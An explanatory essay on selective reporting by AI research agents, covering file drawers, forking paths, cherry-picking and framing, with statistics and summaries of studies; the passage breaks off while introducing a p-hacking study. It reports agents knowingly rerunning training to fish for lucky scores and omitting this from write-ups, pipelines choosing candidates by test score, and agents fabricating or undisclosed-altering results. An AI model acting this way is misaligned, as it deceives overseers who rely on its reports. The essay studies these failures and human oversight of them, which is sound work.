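# Selective reporting by AI researchers and the limits of a veto over finished results

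## Judging an AI researcher by the results it reports

Selective reporting means choosing which parts of a study to report based on how the results came out. Researchers in medicine and psychology have struggled with it for decades. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a code editor and a computing cluster so that they can pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. An AI researcher is one or more of these agents that design and run experiments, analyse the data and write the report. The people in charge often see only the report, which contains claims, numbers and figures but not the work behind them.

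People who receive an AI researcher's report can still reject a result. How much control this gives them over the research depends on what happened before they received the report.

### From goal to decision

In an invented example, a company asks an AI researcher to make its language models better at arithmetic word problems. The AI researcher decides to test whether removing duplicate documents from the training data would help. It plans to train some small models on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, give them all the same 1,000 problems, and compare the share of correct answers. It also has to decide how many models to train, because two models trained in the same way rarely get the same score. Scores vary because a model's starting values and the order of its training data are random. A number called the random seed determines both. A run is one execution of an experiment, with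 one configuration and one random seed.

Suppose the AI researcher does 40 runs, half of them with the filter. Three crash, and two more score so low that a bug seems likely. The researcher decides which runs to exclude, how to average the rest and which statistical test to use. It then writes a two-page report whose main claim is that the filter raised accuracy from 61% to 64%. A manager reads the report and decides whether to adopt the filter for the company's next large model.

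The manager could have stepped in much earlier by changing the goal or asking a different question. They could also have demanded more seeds or harder problems at the design stage, or watched the runs as they finished. Instead, they judged the result. A person has a post-hoc veto if their only power is to accept or reject a result after the AI researcher has produced and presented it. By that point, the AI researcher has reduced 40 runs to one sentence and has alone chosen what to put forward.

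No leading laboratory claims to work in quite this way. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) states that OpenAI's staff still choose what to work on, which findings deserve a follow-up, and whether to scale up, halt or release a system. High-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what the company's agents wrote. Relying purely on a veto over finished results is therefore a limiting case. An organisation approaches it as its staff stop attending to the earlier stages, which can happen without anyone deciding that it should.

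### Four kinds of selection

The sentence about 61% and 64% can be accurate and still mislead the manager. There are four main ways for this to happen.

- The file drawer is the set of studies or runs that a researcher completed and never reported. Example: the AI researcher also tried eight other filters, none of them helped, and the report omits all eight.
- Forking paths are the many defensible choices in an analysis, which can lead from the same data to different answers. Example: one may mark "12.0" right or wrong where the answer key has "12", and the filter looks useful under only one of the two rules.
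- Cherry-picking is reporting the most favourable of several runs, datasets or measures as if it were typical. Example: 64% is the score of the best filtered model, and the filtered models average 61.5%.
- Framing is the choice of emphasis, comparison and wording by which true numbers support a stronger or different conclusion than they warrant. Example: the report bears the title "Filtering improves mathematical reasoning", although the models solved nothing except arithmetic word problems.

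The categories overlap. A researcher who reports the best seed as typical also leaves the other seeds in the file drawer. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out research, lists several reasons to doubt a machine-written manuscript, including a weak baseline and a result picked afterwards from many attempts. A weak baseline is a case of framing, because the baseline is what a researcher compares a new method against, and a weak one makes almost any method look good.

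A fabricated result, unlike a cherry-picked one, is a number that no run produced. For example, an AI researcher might report "64%" without ever having trained a filtered model. A checker who recomputes the figure from the saved data will catch this, because there is no data to recompute it from, but will miss a cherry-picked 64% that came from a real run.

None of the four kinds requires an intention to deceive. If an AI researcher is told to find a filter that works, tries nine and reports the one that did, it has followed its instructions. If it looks for bugs after a disappointing score but moves on after a pleasing one, every bug it fixes is real and every fix improves the code, but the errors that made the filter look better all remain. Human scientists do this too. And a two-page report has to omit most of what happened in 40 runs, whoever writes it. A manager who looked only for lies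 would find none in these examples and would adopt the filter. Whether AI agents sometimes also conceal things knowingly is a separate empirical question, and the evidence on it is mixed.

### p-values, false positives and power

A report like the invented one would normally also include a p-value, say 0.03. Even if the filter had no effect, the two groups of models would differ a little in their average scores by chance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the filter has no effect. People often misread it as the probability that the filter has no effect, which the test alone does not provide. Researchers in many fields treat a p-value below 0.05 as "significant", meaning good enough to count as a finding.

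A false positive is a test result that indicates an effect where there is none. With the threshold at 0.05, about one in twenty tests of a useless filter will give a false positive. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Having few runs or noisy scores lowers power.

Statistical power affects how far a reader can trust positive results, as well as how many real effects the tests miss. Say an AI researcher tests 100 filters, of which 10 help. If power is 80%, the tests pick out 8 of the 10. They also pass 5% of the 90 useless filters, or 4.5 on average, so a little over a third of the "significant" results are false. If power is 30%, the tests find only 3 of the useful filters but still pass 4.5 useless ones, so three in five positive results are false. The researcher has run every test correctly in both cases, and a manager who receives only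 the positive results can't tell which case they are in.

The calculation behind 0.03 assumes that the AI researcher had one hypothesis and one analysis in mind from the start. If it chose the analysis after seeing which one favoured the filter, the formula still gives 0.03, but the number no longer has its usual meaning. To interpret it, the manager would need the attempt count, which is the number of runs and analyses behind a reported result. A report can omit this count and still contain only true statements.

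### How much research AI agents now do

Figures from two of the largest developers suggest that AI agents already do more than fetch references and tidy code, and that these concerns therefore apply now.

In November 2026, OpenAI followed its September publication with a second one, also titled *Research acceleration*. The company estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve a finished model. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates by phase of research for August to October, including 69% for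 communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents do comparatively well at analysing data and writing up findings, the stages where forking paths and framing arise. According to the same article, work that looks complete can still contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a different measure in September 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out an index of how much of the company's own research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that has divided an AI company's work into more than sixty tasks and rated the automation of each from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction, and at level 4, where AI "leads", it can complete most of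 a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any measured area.

Both sets of figures are self-reported, and AI systems did much of the measuring. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the rise up to October may reflect a change in which tasks its staff delegate. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude rate them, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet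 IT之家. Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the only outside review so far. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access and could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the upward trend is harder to doubt, because two competitors using different methods both found a steep rise within the year.

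### Why people end up reading only the report

People still intervene in agents' work. In the six months before OpenAI's September publication, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. But agents now produce more work for each person who could read it. In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025 (its computing power had grown too). Infobae reports that by October the company counted 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times the figure for May, and that two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times. Someone who could read this work ten times as fast as the agents produced it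 would still need about four and a half hours a day just to read it.

A careful look behind a report can take far more work than that. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes how a team gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars in credits and computing, and six days. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' manuscripts and rejected both. The team spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs to understand what had gone wrong. The reviewers could reject poor work just by reading the manuscripts, but they had spent months on the same questions, and few managers know a topic that well.

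Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They expect automation to strain both. Automated researchers can generate more experiments, code and decisions per hour than people can review, and people who no longer do hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Chan and colleagues also see ways automation could help oversight. Agents leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a human's, and automation could free researchers' time for oversight, though a company might use that time to build more capable systems.

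The little evidence on people's actual habits suggests that they check agents' work later and less often. Human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, and that its monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human. Those numbers exclude whatever employees read of the work of agents they launched themselves. But a system that monitors what agents do to a company's computers can't be expected to detect that a results table lacks nine runs. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the share of sessions in which the user approves every action automatically rises from about 20% for newcomers to over 40% with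 experience, according to CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*. Experienced users also interrupt more often, which shows that they are still paying attention, but they wait until something looks wrong. This works much better for catching a crash or a strange command than for catching an omission.

Readers outside a company have even less evidence to judge by. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

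Preregistration, complete run logs and replication by separate models are meant to give people more to judge than the finished report. Without them, the manager in the example can only read the two-page report and accept or reject it. Can someone steer research if they judge only what the AI researcher shows them?

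## Unreported runs and results picked as the best of many

How much a selective report misleads a manager depends mainly on how many things the AI researcher tried, and in simple cases you can calculate the effect in a few lines.

### How often luck produces a finding

Suppose a filter has no effect. A single test at the 5% threshold then comes out negative with probability 0.95. If the AI researcher runs n independent tests, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the others, all of them come out negative with probability 0.95^n. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 1 − 0.95^n, which is 46% for 12 tests and 64% for 20. Tests that share data or trained models tend to come out the same way, so the chance is lower than the formula gives, though it normally stays above 5%.

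A manager who reads about a success will want to know how likely it is to be real. In the earlier case, 10% of the hypotheses are true, power is 80% and the significance threshold is 5%. With 1,000 hypotheses, the tests give significant results for 80 of the 100 true ones and 45 of the 900 false ones, so 64% of the significant results are real.

Now suppose the AI researcher runs ten independent tests of every hypothesis and reports a success if any of them is significant. It will almost certainly report all 100 true hypotheses, because the chance of missing one ten times in a row is 0.2^10, about one in ten million. But each false hypothesis has a 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, chance of producing at least one significant result, which adds about 361 false successes. Although every test was sound, only 100 of the 461 reported successes are real, which is 22%, down from 64%.

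These numbers assume that the ten tests are independent, that every true effect is large enough to give 80% power, and that the reader never learns how many tests were run. Real research meets these assumptions only roughly. If the tests overlap, the share of reported successes that are real lies between 22% and 64%. That share also depends heavily on what fraction of the hypotheses are true. If half were true, a reported success would be real 94% of the time with one test per hypothesis and 71% of the time with ten.

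Disclosing every test can reverse the conclusion. Suppose one test in ten was significant. Reported alone, that test appears to support the hypothesis. But with 80% power, a true hypothesis should give about eight significant results in ten tests, and the chance of exactly one is about four in a million. A false hypothesis gives exactly one 32% of the time. Under these assumptions, the full record nearly rules out the hypothesis.

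The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.005, which brings the chance of any false positive back down to about 5%. The invented report's p-value of 0.03 would fail. But a manager can apply the correction only if they know how many attempts were made.

### How far the best run exceeds the average

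Many machine learning reports give a score without a statistical test. Chance affects scores too, because runs of the same method with different seeds vary around an average. The standard deviation measures how widely they vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 runs is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 is about 2.5 above.

In the invented example, the filtered models averaged 61.5% and the AI researcher reported the best one, at 64%. If there were 20 filtered models with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, chance alone would put the best of them about 2.4 points above the average, which is enough to explain the 64% result.

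The table compares these effects. Its last column uses the same assumptions as the worked example (10% of hypotheses true, 80% power, a 5% threshold).

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one false positive if there is no effect | Lead of the best run over the average, in standard deviations | Share of reported successes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 64% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.2 | 33% |
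| 10 | 40% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.9 | 15% |
| 100 | 99% | 2.5 | 10% |

With 100 attempts per hypothesis, a hypothesis reported as a success still has only a 10% chance of being true, the same as before it was tested. When an agent instead reports the best of many runs, most of that run's lead over the average comes from the first few reruns, and going from 10 runs to 100 adds only one more standard deviation. An agent can therefore make a useless method look respectable without a huge number of runs.

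If the company wants one trained model to put into a product, it makes sense to do ten training runs and keep the best model, provided someone then scores it on fresh problems. But if the manager wants to know whether the filter works, the best run's score is misleading, because the company will use the filter in a new run, and new runs of the same method score 61.5% on average.

### The human file drawer

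The psychologist Robert Rosenthal gave the problem its name in *The File Drawer Problem and Tolerance for Null Results* (1979). He described an extreme possibility in which journals contain the 5% of studies that came out significant by chance, while the other 95% sit in file drawers. To judge how plausible this is for a given finding, he proposed combining the published studies and calculating how many hidden ones, averaging no effect, would make the combined result lose its significance. For ten studies whose results average one standard error above zero, 27 hidden studies would be enough. As a rule of thumb, Rosenthal wanted a finding from ten studies to withstand 60 hidden studies.

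The reasoning assumes that experiments are slow and laborious. Sixty unreported studies of human volunteers would mean years of work in many laboratories, so a finding that could withstand that many looked safe. An AI researcher training small models might produce sixty unreported runs overnight. Rosenthal's calculation also assumes that the hidden studies average zero. Disappointing results would average less than that, so fewer of them would be enough to overturn the finding.

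Measuring unreported results directly requires a list of all the studies that were run. Drug companies seeking approval in the United States had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their trial results, favorable or not. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the published journal articles. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and the companies and their investigators published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, they left 22 unpublished, presented 11 as positive, and published 3 as negative.

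A doctor who read every published trial would have found 94% of them positive, compared with 51% of the trials in the regulator's files. The published effects were also about a third larger on average. From the journals alone, the doctor couldn't have told whether selection had exaggerated a real effect or invented one. The effect was real, since the drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled the regulator's data.

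### Choosing runs by their scores

Epoch AI has found agents picking lucky runs. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe InnovationEval, Epoch's test of whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique as good as a recent human one. Two agents, one running on Anthropic's Fable 5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each had to develop a new way to improve a language model after its main training and beat a strong baseline. Each had 3,000 GPU hours, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. Epoch compared their gains over the baseline with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

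Neither agent came close. When they got stuck, both turned to plain best-of-n selection, repeating nearly identical training runs and getting higher scores through random variation. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both agents knew the higher scores would be spurious and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which are copies of a model saved during training.

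Fable 5 claimed an improvement, but its technique did not improve performance at all. Owen and Bye write that Sol's method achieved, on a generous reading, 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method made training much slower, and some of the gain, including the part from reruns, came from outside the scope of the task. When Epoch counted only the gain within scope and compared scores at similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. That drop reflects corrections for both selection and speed, so it would be wrong to attribute more than half of Sol's gain to picking lucky runs.

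In InnovationEval, the agents themselves decided to rerun. The software around the language model can also select results, without any agent deciding to do so. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for this kind of selection in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a research project from idea to finished paper. Both systems try several versions of an experiment and use a component called a reward function to choose which to develop further or report.

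Machine-learning researchers normally split their data into three sets to guard against reporting a score that is high by luck. They train a model on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and use the test set only once, to score the version they have chosen. If they instead choose a version by its test score, the reported score is the best of several, and they have no unused data left to get an unbiased one.

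Luo and colleagues invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, that could not have been in the underlying models' training data. They ran full research projects and took five candidates from each, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. Then they made a second version of each set by reversing only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A reward function that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates in both versions. The team ran 200 trials per system for each version.

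Both systems picked the candidate with the best training and validation scores less often when the test scores were reversed. Agent Laboratory picked it in 78.5% of trials with the true test scores and 43.5% with the reversed ones. For The AI Scientist v2, the rate fell from 82% to 31.5%. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the weakest candidate with the true scores, but chose it in 49% of trials when the reversal gave it the best test score.

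That is good evidence about which score the systems follow, but weaker evidence about how much their published scores are inflated. With 10,000 test examples, as here, and an accuracy of around 70%, chance moves a score by about half a percentage point, so picking the best of five equally good candidates would add roughly half a point at most. The inflation is larger with a smaller test set and more candidates. Picking the best of 100 candidates on 1,000 problems could add up to 3.6 points, which is more than the improvement from 61% to 64% in the invented report.

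Favourable selection can begin before any results exist. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues asked the systems to pick four of 20 datasets whose difficulty was hidden. When the list included the best known score for each dataset, 47% of The AI Scientist v2's picks came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it did not. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list, which is a poor way to choose but doesn't favour good results. Neither case is selective reporting in the strict sense, because the systems hadn't run anything yet. But a reader of the resulting paper would see results on four datasets without knowing that the system had passed over 16 others, which might have been harder.

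People can also tell an agent to report selectively. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 82 tasks that human researchers find easy and agents often get wrong. In one task, the agent is told to report the one significant experiment out of twelve. If none of the twelve effects existed, chance would produce exactly one significant result 34% of the time, so a good researcher would refuse or at least mention the other eleven. In the benchmark's Mindset category, which covers independent judgement and the courage to disagree with human instructions, success ranged from 46% to 77% across 16 combinations of model and agent software. Each score averages about a dozen tasks, so one task moves it by nearly eight points, and the scores give only a rough idea of how an agent would respond to an order to report selectively.

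### What the write-ups left out

A reader can allow for ten reruns if the report mentions them. In InnovationEval, Fable 5's write-up mentioned its reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. An attentive manager might have asked about the reruns after reading Fable 5's write-up, but nothing in Sol's would have prompted the question. Owen and Bye conclude that people have to check each of the agents' results, which makes it less valuable to have an agent do the research.

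The systems that Luo and colleagues tested also left information out of their papers. For one experiment, the team randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so no method should have scored much above 80% or 70%. But The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had used a small part of the data or made up a new dataset, rather than training on the test data, and did not always disclose this in its papers. Luo and colleagues noticed because they had set the maximum expected score themselves, whereas in ordinary research nobody knows that maximum and a score of 97% looks like a success.

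Shah put the findings more strongly in a talk at a conference on research integrity in Vancouver. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, he said that the agents had fabricated results when experiments went badly, and had run an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. He added that finding this out took a lot of detective work. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, said the core findings were worth taking seriously, but pointed out that such systems carry disclaimers saying that people must oversee every stage. A manager who sees only the report is using the system in a way its developers warn against.

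Other integrity checks test whether the numbers in a paper are genuine. In *Into the Unknown*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers and submit all their working files. An AI judge checked, among other things, whether reported values matched recorded outputs and whether the described method matched the code. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which analyses the resulting 135 papers, states that 21 passed every integrity criterion. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of those 21. Astra was also the judge, which is a reason for some caution about the agents' ranking.

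A low pass rate like this is worrying, but it doesn't measure selection. An agent could train 100 models, report only the best, save the output file and describe the code accurately. A check that traces the reported numbers back to their source would not find the other 99 runs.

### Agents that dropped their best claims

The strongest evidence that agents don't always hide failures comes from the two projects whose manuscripts the expert reviewers rejected. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the study in full. One of these two main projects studied the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other studied how to detect when the inputs to a model for tabular data have drifted beyond what the model can handle. The agents in both projects used Claude Opus 4.8, had $3,000 of credit for model use plus a separate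 computing allowance, and ran hundreds of experiments and checks.

Kirgis and colleagues designed the study partly to avoid a file drawer of unreported results. To show that their systems can do research, some developers have submitted machine-written papers to conferences, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. But a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the acceptances. If a weak paper has a 20% chance of getting in, the chance that at least one of ten such papers gets in is 89%. The AI Scientist v2's developers disclosed that it had three papers under review at a workshop and that one scored above the acceptance threshold.

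The team read the raw exchanges with the language model and all the code the agents had saved. They found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. To their surprise, the agents had started with more marketable claims and given them up in favour of negative results. Ten of the twelve collaborators they had surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not.

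The agent on the personas project, for example, had planned to claim that traits trained into a model carry over to behaviour outside the training. It dropped the claim when an early test found no such effect. Later it compared its method with a rival on an equal training budget, and the result overturned the paper's new main claim. On its last day it spent nine hours of computing on another method, which failed, and it recorded the failure. The agent on the other project had settled on a negative conclusion when a repeat of the experiment on a second model seemed to contradict it. The agent checked the statistics and found an error. The check looks careful, but it was also convenient, because the surprising result contradicted a paper the agent had already drafted.

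But the manuscripts were unreliable. The agents had abandoned promising hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. A test with 30% power misses 70% of real effects, so even an honest report of a negative result from one can lead a manager to drop a good idea. Some of the collaborators thought that settling on a negative result so early was similar to reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. David Africa, who reviewed the personas manuscript, wrote that "the results seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". An agent can report every experiment it ran and still have chosen its data or analysis after seeing the results.

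Two clean projects are also weak evidence of how often agents hide things. If agents hid failed runs in 30% of all projects, a check of two projects would still have a 49% chance of finding nothing. Ruling out a rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence would take 29 clean projects. The team acknowledge the small sample, and they say in their essay for AI as Normal Technology that they are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon automate AI research. That position is a reason to scrutinize their negative verdict on the agents' abilities, but it gives them no obvious motive to find the agents honest.

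InnovationEval has the same limitation, though its result points the other way. Both of its agents repeated runs in the hope of a lucky result, but on only one task. It establishes that current agents sometimes do this knowingly, but not how often.

### Why the findings differ

Difficulty alone can't explain the contrast, because the agents in both studies failed at what they had set out to do. Those in InnovationEval then kept rerunning until the score rose, while those that Kirgis and colleagues followed wrote papers about negative results.

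The most likely reason seems to be that the goals were different. Epoch told its agents to beat a baseline, so a careful finding that some technique doesn't work would have counted as failure, and each rerun offered another chance of a higher score. Kirgis and colleagues asked open questions and told the agents that reviewers would judge the papers by the standards of a leading AI conference. Those agents had no single score to raise, and a negative result still answered the question. The two systems that Luo and colleagues tested fit the pattern, since their reward functions favour candidates with high scores.

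Differences between models may contribute but probably matter less. Epoch tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Kirgis and colleagues mainly tested Opus 4.8, and Luo and colleagues used older models. Opus 4.8 was honest in the two projects, but it does not seem to be more honest than Fable 5 in general. In *Into the Unknown*, it met only about 65% of the integrity criteria, roughly the same as Fable 5, and none of its 15 papers met them all.

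The amount of searching differed as well. Both of Kirgis and colleagues' main projects ended with more than half of the credit for model use unspent, and both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. An agent that stops early has fewer lucky results to choose from. If later models become more persistent and use the whole budget, they will have to be just as honest with many more chance successes to choose from.

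Finally, the investigators looked for somewhat different things. Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or misrepresented experiments. Epoch objected to reruns even when the write-up briefly mentioned them, and Luo and colleagues examined a choice the software makes before the write-up begins. An agent that chose the best of five versions by test score and kept a full record of all five could pass the check by Kirgis and colleagues but fail the one by Luo and colleagues.

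None of these studies gave the same model the same question with and without a score to beat, which would directly test the goal-based explanation. If that explanation is right, the manager in the invented example made selective reporting more likely by telling the AI researcher to make the models better at word problems, because only an improvement would count as success. If the manager had asked whether removing duplicate documents helps, a negative result would also have answered the question.

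## Flexible analysis of the same data

An AI researcher that reports every run still has to choose how to analyse the data, and most of the decisions in an analysis have more than one defensible option. If it makes those decisions after seeing the data, it can reach a favourable answer without making an error.

### How the choices multiply

In the invented example, three of the 40 runs crashed and two had suspiciously low scores. The table lists five decisions behind the claim that the filter works, each with three options that a competent statistician could defend.

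| Decision | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | Leave out the crashed runs | Leave out the crashed runs and the two low scores | Replace all five with new runs |
| Outcome measure | Exact match with the answer key | Accept "12.0" for "12" | Partial credit for correct working |
| Control variables | None | Model size | Model size and computing cluster |
| Statistical model | Compare the groups' averages | Compare their medians | Analyse every answer to every problem |
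| Stopping point | 20 runs | 30 runs | 40 runs |

Control variables are factors that an analysis adjusts for to make a comparison fairer, such as model size if the filtered models happened to be slightly larger. Any option in one row can go with any option in the others, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243, possible analyses. Two more decisions with three options each would bring the number to 2,187. Hardly anyone would run that many by hand, but an agent can write a script that runs them all and sorts them by p-value.

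If the filter has no effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 12 of the 243 will be significant on average. The analyses overlap, so the chance of at least one false positive is lower than it would be for 243 independent tests. But the AI researcher needs only one significant result to write a positive report.

The choice of when to stop an experiment is easy to overlook. Suppose the AI researcher is testing a filter that has no effect. If the researcher checks the p-value at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, it will get a false positive about 14% of the time. The report would give the correct number of runs, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that the AI researcher would have kept going if the p-value had been 0.08.

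In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used simulated data with no effect to test four practices that were common among psychologists: choosing between two outcome measures, adding participants after looking at the results, choosing whether to adjust for a control variable, and dropping one of the experimental conditions. Each practice raised the rate of false positives somewhat, and all four together raised it far more than any one did alone.

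### Why a single analysis can be enough

Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The Garden of Forking Paths* that the problem can arise even when a researcher had the hypothesis in mind beforehand and ran only one analysis, rather than trying many and keeping the best.

A p-value calculation assumes that the researcher would have analysed any other dataset in the same way. A textbook test calculates T(y; φ), where T is the test result, y is the data and φ is the set of analytic choices, which is fixed. A researcher who looks at the data before choosing calculates T(y; φ(y)), because different data would have led to different choices. The usual formula still assumes that φ is fixed.

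Suppose that half of the 1,000 problems in the invented example take one step to solve and half take several. The AI researcher sees that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models is larger on the multi-step problems. It decides that this is because duplicates crowd out varied examples of reasoning, which sounds sensible, and tests the filter on the multi-step problems only. If the gap had been larger on the one-step problems, the researcher would have tested the filter on those and found an equally sensible reason.

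Suppose that the filter does nothing and that luck affects the two halves independently and to the same degree. Since the AI researcher always tests the half with the larger gap, its one test is significant whenever either half would have been. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95², or just under 10%. This is nearly double the usual 5% false positive rate, and the same as if the researcher had run both tests and hidden one. But it hid nothing, and it could truthfully tell the manager that it ran only one test.

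Choosing an analysis after the data come in does no such harm if the choice doesn't depend on how the results look. If the AI researcher had picked the multi-step problems because the company's customers mostly ask those, the rate would have stayed at 5%. To tell the two cases apart, the manager would have to know what the AI researcher would have done with different data, and no project file contains that information.

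### Human teams and AI analysts

Disagreement among honest experts gives some idea of how much these choices matter. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a significant bias and nine did not. Someone who had hired only one team would have received a competent report and had no way of knowing that other teams had reached the opposite conclusion.

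Studies like this take months or years to organise. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, replaced the human teams with AI agents built on four language models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. The agents worked on the question about referees and two others. They used data from a randomised trial by METR to test whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and data from American election surveys to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely.

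Each agent worked alone, with up to an hour to clean the data, choose a method, write the code and report a verdict. All agents given the same question had to estimate the same quantity, so disagreements came from the analysis, not from different readings of the question. A separate AI auditor read the full transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate outputs. It rejected runs in which the agent invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or handled uncertainty badly. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

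Even among the runs that passed, the agents reached conflicting conclusions on all three questions. On the television question, some estimates were positive and others negative. The agents differed in how many control variables they used, which type of regression they ran, how they calculated uncertainty and how they combined survey years.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the persona, the attitude that the prompt told an agent to adopt. One persona was neutral, one expected the hypothesis to be false and one expected it to be true. Two others required the agent to search for analyses that supported the hypothesis. The more extreme of these required it to maximise the evidence by any means and to leave the purpose of the exercise out of its report.

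The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the most extreme persona than with the sceptical one on the television question, and 66 points higher on the programming question. Merely expecting the hypothesis to be true or false made a modest difference. Agents with the same persona but different language models also diverged substantially on the referee and programming questions.

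This comes close to the direct test missing from the evidence on unreported runs. The same models analysed the same data with and without an instruction to find support, and the instruction changed their conclusions. But the prompts were much blunter than anything in the invented example. A manager who says "make our models better at word problems" sets a goal without ordering a search for favourable analyses, so the effect there might be far smaller.

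The auditor rejected 57% of runs with the most extreme persona and 23% of neutral ones, which narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. It had far more information than a manager who reads only the report. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models tested, so it may have missed some of the same problems as the analysts.

Other results suggest that an agent's persona matters less than this. *SocSci-Repro-Bench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study in which Claude Code and OpenAI's programming agent Codex each carried out an open-ended statistical analysis twenty times. Personas changed the agents' methods but not their aggregate estimates. The agents' interpretation, or framing, of those estimates was more easily swayed. However, individual runs can vary widely even when the aggregate stays the same, and a manager normally gets the report of only one run.

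### Requests that agents refuse and requests they accept

P-hacking means trying different analyses until the p-value falls below the threshold. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents do this under pressure. They ran 640 sessions in which Claude Code or Codex analysed data from one of four published political science papers that had found little or no effect. They used eight prompts, which combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure for a significant result, for an average of ten sessions per combination of agent, paper and prompt.

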